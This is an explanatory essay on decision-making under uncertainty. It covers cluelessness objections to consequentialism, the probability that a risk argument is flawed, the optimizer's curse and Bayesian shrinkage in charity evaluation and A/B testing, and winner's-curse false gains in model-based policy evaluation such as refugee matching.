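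MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out Lenman's objection to consequentialism. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether an act is right, because they can foresee only a tiny share of its consequences. The Holocaust changed who was born afterwards, with mostly unknown consequences, so a consequentialist could not say whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since Hitler obviously did act wrongly, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

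J. J. C. Smart thought that remote effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on an act is more likely to grow with each generation. Another answer, that the good and bad effects cancel out, is very unlikely to hold in any actual case. Suppose helping the woman is worth 1 and also has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each independently and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. These effects add up to exactly zero less than 1% of the time. The standard deviation of their total is 100, and it grows with the square root of the number of effects. Helping turns out better than walking past only 50.4% of the time.

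The effects cancel in expectation. Each contributes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the expected value of helping is still 1. Greaves argues that for any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If so, zero is the right estimate for such effects, and a maximiser can leave them out.

Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. The general form of this principle contradicts itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of ½, but listing ten colours, including red, gives it 1/10. Greaves accepts that the general principle fails but thinks some restricted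 version must be true, though nobody has yet stated it. Without such a version, people would have no basis for treating an unfamiliar coin as equally likely to land either way, or for drawing conclusions from medical trials.

Lenman also questions whether there is any reason to go by expected value other than that it leads to the best actual results, which he thinks nobody can know. The MIT notes suggest that expected value may be part of the criterion of rightness itself, in which case it needs no such defence. They add that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

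Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, answers on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act. Continuing the example, suppose people help 10,000 times and the hidden effects of each act are independent. The foreseeable benefits total 10,000 and the hidden effects have a standard deviation of 10,000, so the overall total is positive about 84% of the time. After 40,000 acts, it is positive about 98% of the time. This supports following a good strategy, which for Burch-Brown could be a rule, a character trait or the direct pursuit of expected value. The argument assumes that hidden effects behave like draws from a stable probability distribution, and Burch-Brown concedes that it is hard to specify when they do.

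Others think the objection would prove little even if people were clueless. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012) argues that it should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. A later essay with the same title as Lenman's, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, says that the question of what matters comes before whether anyone can reliably track it.

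### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves calls the old woman's case simple cluelessness, and thinks a different kind is harder to dismiss. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect one option to have much better indirect effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, charity evaluators rate the Against Malaria Foundation highly mainly because the insecticide-treated bed nets it gives out prevent the deaths of young children. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they may have children of their own and parents may have fewer children when more survive. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few, and these population effects could be larger than the benefit to the children saved.

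The principle of indifference does not justify assigning a probability of ½ each to the world being overpopulated and underpopulated, because the arguments for the two views are not symmetrical.

Suppose saving the children is worth 10, and the population effect is worth either 100 or −100. If the population effect has a 50% chance of being good, its expected value is 0 and the donation's is 10. At 40%, the population effect's expected value is −20 and the donation's is −10. At 60%, the donation's expected value is 30. Leaving the population effect out of the model is equivalent to assuming 50%, which may be no better supported than 40% or 60%.

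Greaves takes seriously the view that the donor should settle on one probability and maximise expected value, but also explores keeping a range, say from 40% to 60%. Donating is better than keeping the money at some probabilities in the range and worse at others, so the donor needs a new rule for choosing. A liberal rule permits any option unless another is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other is better at any probability in the range, so it permits neither. On a third rule, it is indeterminate which option is permissible. Greaves finds the third rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but none of the three determines which option the donor should choose.

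It is also unclear how unusual these cases are. Greaves points out that choosing a career or deciding whether to give up caffeine has the same structure, and most people make such choices without much distress. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell 2019) models the problem without ranges of probabilities and still holds that orthodox decision theory can't handle it.

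*Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) develops a way to set aside the effects an agent is clueless about and decide based on the rest. A donor could then choose the bed nets because of the children they save. But the resulting rankings can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that no option ranks highest.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Some omissions rest on an argument that the outcome is impossible, or nearly so. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The probability the agent needs is

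P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given". Their example is a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

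The same correction matters for the disaster worth −1,000,000, whose probability in the model was 1 in 1,000,000. If the model has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the disaster's probability in that case is 1 in 1,000, its overall probability is about 1.1 in 100,000. Its contribution to the option's expected value changes from −1 to about −11.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Even a correct calculation can rest on an inadequate model or theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin put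 the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

Particle accelerators provide a more direct test. One analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument failed somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger.

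Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can raise or lower a probability estimate in general. But when the argument's estimate for a disaster is one in a billion, almost any probability one might assign if the argument fails is higher. The correction matters only for very small probabilities, since one that turns 0.001% into 0.002% would turn 10% into 10.001%.

This reasoning need not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism either way, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. This argument is close to Greaves's treatment of simple cluelessness.

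The hardest figure to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think this is too bold to assume without further argument, but admit that nobody has much idea of the right figure.

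A maximiser's choice can depend entirely on the chance of disaster if the model is unsound. In the earlier example, the option brought a benefit of 5 and the model had a 1% chance of being unsound. She should take the option if the chance of disaster given an unsound model is 1 in 100,000, which makes the option worth about 3.9, but not if that chance is 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth about −6.

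This figure matters less when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A later study of the Geneva collider combined three arguments, which were that any black holes would evaporate, that those that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they lost it too, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have. If such arguments rely on the same theory, a mistake in it could undermine several at once, so multiplying their chances of failure would make the conclusion look safer than it is.

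## Why the option that looks best is usually overvalued

An agent who maximises expected value should expect disappointment even if her estimates contain no systematic mistake. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because the agent selected it for that reason. They suggested that this may be one reason decision makers are sceptical of the analyses they receive.

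The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions and tenders. If several builders bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins, the winner is probably someone who underestimated the cost. Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse* that the two problems have a similar mathematical structure.

### Disappointment without bias

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero. Suppose all of an agent's estimates are unbiased. As before, V is an option's true value, M is the model's estimate of it, b is the best option and c is the one she chooses. M(c) is never lower than M(b), because she picks the highest estimate. M(b) equals V(b) on average, because it is unbiased. And V(b) is at least V(c), because no option is worth more than the best. So, on average,

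M(c) ≥ V(b) ≥ V(c)

The expected disappointment is the average of M(c) − V(c). It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the best option always gets the highest estimate. The first inequality also means that it is at least as large as the expected loss.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options that are all worth 0. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the agent expects 0.85 and gets 0. The lowest estimate averages −0.85 and the middle one 0, so the three together are right on average. But the agent acts only on the highest, which is above zero unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight.

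With more options, a large positive error somewhere on the list becomes more likely:

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds less to the expected disappointment than going from 10 to 100. Disappointment is also proportional to the size of the errors. An agent who compares 100 equally good options, using estimates with errors of 20 points, should expect to be disappointed by about 50 points.

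As in a choice between two options, errors that the estimates share do less harm, because they largely cancel when the options are compared. If the errors in the three estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.27.

### When the options differ in value

Real options are rarely all worth the same. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced, but the figures they first published for the expected disappointment were wrong. The table below shows some of the rows from their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The estimation errors again have a standard deviation of 1.

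| Gap between neighbouring options | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the choice depends more on those values and less on estimation error. But it shrinks much more slowly than the printed figures suggested. At a gap of 1.0, the agent picks the best option almost three times out of four, yet still overestimates the value of her choice by 0.54 on average.

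Smith and Winkler say only that their simulation model contained an error, but the printed figures closely match the average of M(c) − V(b), the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option, which the agent may not have chosen. Suppose the options are worth 0, 1 and 2. The agent picks the best one 73% of the time, the middle one 22% and the worst one 5%, so on average she loses 0.22 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.32 by not always picking the best. Adding this to the printed figure of 0.22 gives the corrected figure of 0.54.

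### An inflated forecast is not a wrong choice

Disappointment is how far the result falls short of the forecast, while loss is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. In the example of three options worth 0, the agent's forecast is 0.85 too high, but she loses nothing because no other choice would have been better. If a model instead values the second-best option correctly but undervalues the best one so badly that the agent chooses the second-best, she gets exactly what she expected and still loses the difference in value between the two.

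Gelman stresses that the optimizer's curse is a problem of overoptimistic forecasts, not bad decisions. He considers a decision tree in which an agent will face one of several situations, each with two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate may be the best she can do in every situation. But if she averages those higher estimates to value the whole tree, the answer will be too high.

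An inflated forecast can still be expensive. Suppose an organisation makes ten decisions, each between two equally good options whose values it estimates with errors of 1 point. It loses nothing by its choices, but it overestimates their combined value by about 5.6 points and may have committed to spending money it will never receive.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent expected before she made it. Suppose the true values of options of a certain type are normally distributed around μ with a standard deviation of τ. This distribution is the prior, and τ is its spread. An estimate M equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v, given the estimate, is proportional to

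exp[−(v − μ)²/(2τ²)] × exp[−(M − v)²/(2σ²)]

As a function of v, this product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where the two pulls on v balance:

(v − μ)/τ² = (M − v)/σ²

Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

v = αM + (1 − α)μ, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Shrinkage corrects an estimate by replacing it with a weighted average of the original estimate and the prior mean. The weight on the original estimate, α, is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. As the errors grow relative to those differences, α falls from near 1 towards 0, and the corrected estimate moves from the original estimate towards the prior mean.

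Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the spread is 10, and the agent is choosing between these two options:

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight α | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 12 | 5 | 100/125 = 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Option B | 20 | 20 | 100/500 = 0.2 | 4 |

An agent who takes the estimates at face value picks B and does 5.6 worse on average than if she had picked A. B would be the better choice only if its estimate exceeded 48. B still has about a 29% chance of being worth more than A.

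If all the options have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, shrinkage improves the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the agent makes the same choice. With a prior mean of 0 and a weight of 0.8 on each estimate, estimates of 20, 15 and 10 become 16, 12 and 8.

A difference in priors can reverse a ranking even if the estimates are equally reliable. Suppose the estimates for two programmes each get a weight of 0.5. The first programme is estimated at 12, and programmes of its kind are usually worth 10. The second is estimated at 14, and programmes of its kind are usually worth 0. The corrected estimates are 11 for the first and 7 for the second.

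The agent can also carry on as before, and she often knows the value of doing so much more accurately than the value of anything new. Suppose she knows her current programme is worth 10. She considers several new ones with a prior mean of 0, a spread of 10 and estimation errors of 10, so the weight on each estimate is 0.5. If the best-looking new programme has an estimate of 16, its corrected value is 8. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the new programmes, but it puts them all below her current one, so she shouldn't adopt any of them.

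Picking the option with the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the curse back, but only if the prior and the sizes of the errors are right. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) doubted this, because the corrected values are just another set of estimates. Another answered with a passage from Smith and Winkler about what each set of estimates is conditional on. The original estimates are unbiased for a given true value, so repeated estimates of an option worth 10 average 10. The corrected estimates are unbiased given the original estimates. For example, if the true values of all the options that the agent estimates at 12 with an error of 5 average 9.6, the corrected estimate for each is 9.6. The agent needs this second property because she knows the estimates when she chooses, but not the true values. Selecting the highest corrected estimate adds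 no further bias because the correction already takes into account everything the selection is based on.

Another reader gave an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an almost exact label of 50. Nine others each contain 45 coins but have unreliable labels. Each of these labels is the true number of coins plus the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 20. The labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five of the nine boxes look better than the reliable one. Someone who picks the box labelled 60 gets 15 coins fewer than she expected, but only 5 fewer than she would have got from the reliable box.

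### When a high estimate is a warning

Shrinkage requires the agent to know which estimates are unreliable. If she doesn't know, a very high estimate may itself be a sign of unreliability.

Suppose true values again have a mean of 0 and a spread of 10. Half of the estimates have errors of 5 and the other half have errors of 40, but the agent can't tell which are which. An estimate of 10 probably belongs to the reliable half. An estimate of 40 almost certainly doesn't, because a reliable estimate would hardly ever be that high. Averaging over both possibilities gives these results:

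| Estimate | Chance that it is reliable | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 5.9 |
| 20 | 46% | 7.9 |
| 30 | 12% | 4.3 |
| 40 | 1% | 2.6 |

The agent should prefer the option estimated at 20, or even the one estimated at 10, to the one estimated at 40.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, found the same pattern in a model of success. *A normative theory of luck* attributes the pattern to settings where success strongly reinforces itself, as when early sales of a book get it onto a bestseller list that brings in more sales. The most exceptional successes tend to come from these settings, where early luck can matter more than merit, so an exceptional success can be a sign of less merit than a moderate one.

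Tougher selection can have a similar result. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens modelled performance in each period as skill plus noise. They showed that the average skill of those who survive selection may first rise and then fall, even though skill in their model is unrelated to risk-taking.

These results depend on how much reliability varies. If all estimates have the same normally distributed error, the expected true value always rises with the estimate. A commenter in the discussion of Chris Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) suspected that Denrell and Liu's result applies to philanthropy, since estimates of the value of AI safety research are far less certain than estimates of the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people. He also asked whether the effect would disappear if the evaluator knew how reliable each estimate was.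 It would if errors were normal and the options shared a common prior, because the evaluator could then weight each estimate correctly, and at any known level of reliability a higher estimate implies a higher expected true value.

### Ranking charities

Charity evaluators are especially vulnerable to the optimiser's curse because they compare many programmes with very different amounts of evidence. The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulates an evaluator that ranks 30 programmes by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. In 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the programme it ranked first by about 50 lives, or 25%. That programme was truly the best slightly more than half the time, and it was usually among the best three.

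The results were much worse when some estimates were less reliable than others. titotal made 15 of the 30 programmes "speculative", with the same distribution of true values as the well-evidenced ("grounded") ones but errors of 200 instead of 50. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Using the estimates to choose between the top speculative programme and the top grounded one gave the wrong answer about 70% of the time. Always choosing the top grounded programme saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the programme with the highest estimate overall.

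The highest of 15 normally distributed estimates is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. Estimates of grounded programmes have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²) = 112, so the top one averages 194. Estimates of speculative programmes have a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) = 224, so the top one averages 388 and looks twice as good. But the shrinkage weights are 0.8 for grounded programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones, so the top grounded programme has an average true value of 155 and the top speculative programme only 78, which makes it half as good on average.

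When titotal applied these weights, the evaluator chose grounded programmes 90% of the time and picked the better of the two finalists 75% of the time. It also saved more lives than under either a grounded-only or a speculative-only policy. The grounded-only policy is a constraint that needs no weights, and with these figures it comes within 1 or 2% of the corrected maximiser. But the simulation gives both groups the same distribution of true values. If the true values of speculative programmes were much higher on average, or varied much more, excluding them would lose more value.

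GiveWell, which recommends charities largely on their estimated cost-effectiveness, does not explicitly correct for the optimiser's curse. According to titotal, it believes that its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the problem. It does adjust some estimates for weak evidence. Treating children for parasitic worms looks valuable mainly because it may raise their later incomes, and the evidence for that comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. GiveWell therefore multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13.

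titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction for the curse on top of this factor, because both adjust for the possibility that the experiment got a lucky result. But titotal is not fully persuaded by GiveWell's defence. If GiveWell examines two programmes equally closely and one remains far more uncertain, treating the two estimates as equally valid still seems to favour the uncertain one. titotal does approve of GiveWell's fund for top charities, which is limited to programmes supported by many randomised trials. That limit works like the grounded-only policy in the simulation.

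In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it doesn't know whether its adjustments and its approach to the optimizer's curse are correct. To find out, it would have to compare its best guesses with true values, which it usually can't observe. It plans to rely more on evidence from outside its models, such as expert opinion and historical track records, than on further modelling.

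### The prior that nobody has

Chris Smith, who was once the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, argues that Bayesian corrections for the optimizer's curse are often unrealistic, because in many of the cases where philanthropists most need a prior, it is very hard to defend any particular one. He also thinks it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

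Smith's main example is deworming in places where almost all infections are light and caused by whipworm or giant roundworm. Such infections have few obvious symptoms. The case for treating them depends on extrapolating, through a long series of discounts and assumptions, from a study in an area with much heavier infections and other species of worm. Smith doubts that even careful people can do this reliably. He would give more weight to a survey of experts, which he expects would favour other health programmes.

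titotal recommends the correction but lists similar difficulties. An evaluator sees only the spread of the estimates, which mixes real differences with errors. Suppose 30 estimates have a standard deviation of 112. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the true values must have one of 100, and the right weight is 0.8. If the errors are really 100, the true values have a standard deviation of only 50 and the weight is 0.2. The same list of estimates is compatible with both.

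The curse is worse if very large errors are more common than a normal curve implies, and milder if exceptionally good programmes are. Correlated errors also make it milder, so an evaluator who ignores the correlation will correct too much. If analysts have already re-examined the leading programmes, they will have removed some of the inflation.

One commenter replied to Smith that an evaluator can just specify a prior, and that any particular prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend. Smith answered that the programmes at the top of a long list are likely to be overestimated even if evaluators overestimate no more often than they underestimate. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that nobody knows whether a correction will be too strong or too weak, and that the order of the programmes is what matters.

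An evaluator who leaves the estimates unadjusted is still assuming a prior. In the formula, a weight of 1 for an estimate with errors is correct only if the prior has an unlimited spread, which would mean that before seeing the evidence, the evaluator considered a programme worth a million points about as plausible as one worth ten. Most rough guesses at a prior are easier to defend than this assumption.

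A rough guess at the prior may also be enough. Suppose options A and B have estimates of 12 and 20. If the prior mean is 0, A has the higher corrected value for any prior spread below about 23, so an agent who can't decide between a spread of 5 and one of 20 can still be confident that she should pick A. If the spread is 10, A has the higher corrected value for any prior mean below about 9.3. But she also needs to know how large the errors are. With a prior mean of 0 and a spread of 10, reducing the standard deviation of B's error from 20 to 10 raises its corrected value to 10, above A's 9.6. Smith's objection is strongest in cases like this, where plausible assumptions lead to different choices and the agent can't check them.

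Smith doesn't claim to have a complete solution, but he suggests favouring programmes that look good under several models, being sceptical of those that look good under only one, and gathering more information. He would also put more effort into preparing society to handle problems as they arise, which depends less on predicting them. The same commenter replied that these suggestions are sensible for anyone who deals with uncertainty. For example, a group that picked projects at random would avoid the curse but would still want to evaluate them with several models and learn more.

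Changing the method of selection doesn't necessarily remove the curse. An evaluator might choose the programme that looks good under the most models, but luck can also inflate that number. *The Satisficer's Curse*, a working paper, extends the problem to people who accept an option because its estimate passes a threshold. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and someone accepts only options with estimates above 10. The accepted options will on average be worth less than their estimates, even though the person never looks for the highest estimate. titotal adds that intuition is no safer than calculation, because it can also be wrong, and ranking programmes by intuition might make the curse worse.

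Shrinkage also assumes that errors average zero before selection, so it can't correct a shared error that makes the model overvalue a whole class of options.

### When a correction improves the decision

A correction may improve a forecast without leading to a better choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined this in *Valuing Winners* for companies that test several treatments, such as two versions of a web page, and adopt the one with the best average result.

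They distinguish three quantities. The selective winner's curse is M(c) − V(c), how far the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value. The global winner's curse is M(c) − V(b), how far the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best treatment. Regret is their term for loss, V(b) − V(c). These are related by

selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

The same arithmetic connects Smith and Winkler's corrected figure to the printed one: 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. When analysing past experiments, a company should care about the selective curse if it wants to know how much the winning web page will earn, and about regret if it only wants the better page. Regret depends on which treatment the company picks, not on the estimate it reports.

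Many corrections therefore have no effect on regret. The bootstrap, a common method, resamples the data many times to see how much the winner's estimate tends to exceed the truth, then subtracts that amount. The company has already picked the winner from the original averages, so it still adopts the same treatment.

Some corrections make the choice worse. Sample splitting uses half the data to choose a treatment and the other half to estimate its value. The estimate is unbiased because luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, but the company makes its choice using only half the data.

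Suppose a company tests two treatments on 50 people each. Individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one treatment is better by 2 points on average. If the company chooses using all the data, it picks the worse treatment 16% of the time and loses 0.32 points on average. If it chooses using half the data, it can use the other half to get an unbiased forecast, but it picks the worse treatment 24% of the time and its average loss rises by 50%, to 0.48 points.

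Berman and colleagues compared the methods in simulated experiments with 20 to 100 participants, running each set-up 20,000 times. No method was best for every purpose. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting gave the most accurate average forecasts. It splits the data in two, repeats the analysis with the halves swapped, and averages the results. When one treatment was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate did well because there was little inflation to remove. To minimise regret, they recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages whenever the treatments differ, and they give the same advice for simulations based on real experiments from an online testing platform.

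This differs from titotal's result, where correcting the estimates nearly doubled the number of lives saved, because titotal's estimates weren't equally reliable. The main simulations in *Valuing Winners* assign equal numbers of people to two treatments whose results vary equally, so both averages shrink by the same weight and stay in the same order. In titotal's model, the errors are four times as large for speculative programmes as for grounded ones, so the weights differ and the order often changes.

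A correction can also matter when a company must decide whether a new version is worth the cost of replacing a well-tested one. An inflated estimate might persuade it to pay for an improvement that doesn't exist. But Berman and colleagues warn that removing the bias usually makes the estimate more variable, which makes it harder to tell whether the new version is better. A company that insists on strong evidence may then reject a worthwhile change.

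## What happens when the search goes beyond the evidence

People usually build a value model from records of past choices. Testing it on more records of the same kind shows how accurate it is for similar choices. But a maximiser picks the option with the highest estimate of all, which is often one that few people have tried. The estimate for such an option can be far too high because there are few records to correct it.

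### An accurate model and a worthless recommendation

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a simple case in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. In a numerical version of it, a doctor can set a treatment at any level from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily to 100 points at a level of 0.99, then drops to 0 at 1. Past doctors chose levels at random, and the analyst has unlimited, perfectly recorded data on the results.

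The analyst fits a straight line through zero. The best-fitting slope is (1 + 0.99) × 100/2 = 99.5, so the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 points at the highest level. A maximiser chooses that level and gets nothing, although a level of 0.99 would have given her 100 points.

This model is good by the usual tests. It is within 1.5 points of the truth at 99% of treatment levels and explains 96% of the variation in results. If the peak were at 0.999, the model would explain 99.6% of the variation, but the maximiser would still lose all 100 points.

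More data of the same kind would not help, because no straight line can represent a benefit that rises and then falls. A model's inability to represent the truth is called misspecification.

Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they needed one because their example has only one dimension. Real decisions usually depend on many characteristics, which leaves more room for gaps in the data. With ten yes-or-no facts about each person and 43 places to send them, there are 1,024 × 43 = 44,032 combinations. In a data set of 33,000 people, at least a quarter of these combinations must have no one in them.

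### Why a second sample does not help

Sample splitting, which gives an unbiased forecast when a company compares two web pages, does not help in the treatment example. Both halves of the data produce the same line, so the second half confirms the prediction of 99.5.

A more flexible model could fit both the rise and the fall, but it could also fit noise. Analysts therefore use regularisation, which favours small or simple effects unless the data strongly support larger ones. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation can create false gains even if the model can represent the truth.

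Suppose an agency sends people to city A or city B. Each person has a score x, and the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People with score x get a result of 10x on average in either city, so moving them between cities achieves nothing. In the past, the agency sent almost everyone to B.

The model has one coefficient for the effect of x everywhere and another for its additional effect in B. The data from B show that the two add up to 10, but A has too few people to determine how much each contributes. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Splitting the effect into 10 and 0 gives a penalty of 100, while 5 and 5 gives 50, so ridge regression splits it equally.

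For someone with score x, the model now predicts 10x in B and 5x in A, so a score of −1 gives predictions of −10 and −5. A maximiser therefore sends everyone with a negative score to A. The model predicts that this will raise the average result by 2 points, but the true gain is zero. A second model fitted to new data would split the effect in the same way and predict the same gain.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the model's prediction error can shrink towards zero as the data grow while the false gain persists. In their proof, the share of people sent to A also shrinks. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would reveal that the cities were equally good.

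### How researchers check their own recommendations

In model-based evaluation, researchers use a model's predictions to estimate what would have happened under choices that nobody made, because those outcomes can't be observed. To find out how common the practice is, Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for papers published from 2015 to 2024 and found 875 candidates. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to narrow these to 111 based on titles and abstracts, then read those in full. Of these, 55 fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement.

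Of the 55 papers, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the decision with the same model that had chosen it. Twenty-five papers defended their results by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability across samples. Four fitted a separate evaluation model to separate data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the researchers having optimised the decision.

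The survey covers only papers from one journal that advertised an improvement in their abstracts, so it can't show how common the problem is in research generally. It shows that the method could not have ruled out the reported improvements being false, not that they were false.

### Gains where none were possible

Bastani and colleagues then tested the method on a realistic problem. American resettlement agencies assign refugees to places around the country and record whether they have a job after 90 days. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and others proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in each place and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total employment. Published estimates of the resulting increase in employment range from 22% to 75%, and all are model-based.

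The simulation copies the 2018 setting, with the same kinds of refugees and 43 locations, but sets a refugee's chance of employment to half a personal effect plus half a location effect. Suppose two refugees have personal effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations, with room for one person each, have effects of 0.5 and 0.1. Sending the first refugee to the first location and the second to the second gives chances of 0.55 and 0.15, which add up to 0.70. Swapping them gives 0.35 each, for the same total. Because the two effects are added together, no assignment can raise total expected employment when every location is full.

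In each run, the researchers fitted a model to 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to assign 1,000 new ones. The method from 2018, which adds up many small decision trees for each location, predicted that employment would rise by around 60%. Two other kinds of model also predicted false gains, though smaller ones. The researchers warn against concluding that those models are safer, because they had the larger errors in other versions of the simulation.

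They also re-evaluated the assignments with models fitted to resampled training data. This nearly eliminated the false gain for one kind of model and reduced it for the 2018 method, but it didn't help with a stable but misspecified regression, because its errors were the same in every sample.

The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can estimate a large gain when there is none. As Bastani and colleagues say, the simulation does not show that refugee matching fails, because in reality some refugees may well do better in some places than in others.

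### Estimates that do not depend on the model

When past assignments were effectively random, researchers can use inverse probability weighting to evaluate a policy from real outcomes alone. They take the people whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and weight each by one divided by the chance of that assignment. This needs no model of employment, but it uses very little of the data. If 43 locations were equally common, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where the algorithm would have sent them. If 34% of them were employed, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 19 percentage points either way.

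Bastani and colleagues think the winner's curse is most dangerous with a medium amount of data, enough to fit a model that passes the usual tests but too little to check its recommendations in this way.

They sent their criticism to the 2018 researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with model-free estimates from real records. They also used a combined method, which corrects the model's predictions using the actual outcomes of the refugees who match. It is reliable if either the model or the assignment probabilities are right. The table shows some of their estimates of the employment gain, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The actual employment rate was about 34%.

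| Data and models | Model-based | Model-free | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2018 | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| As in 2018, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
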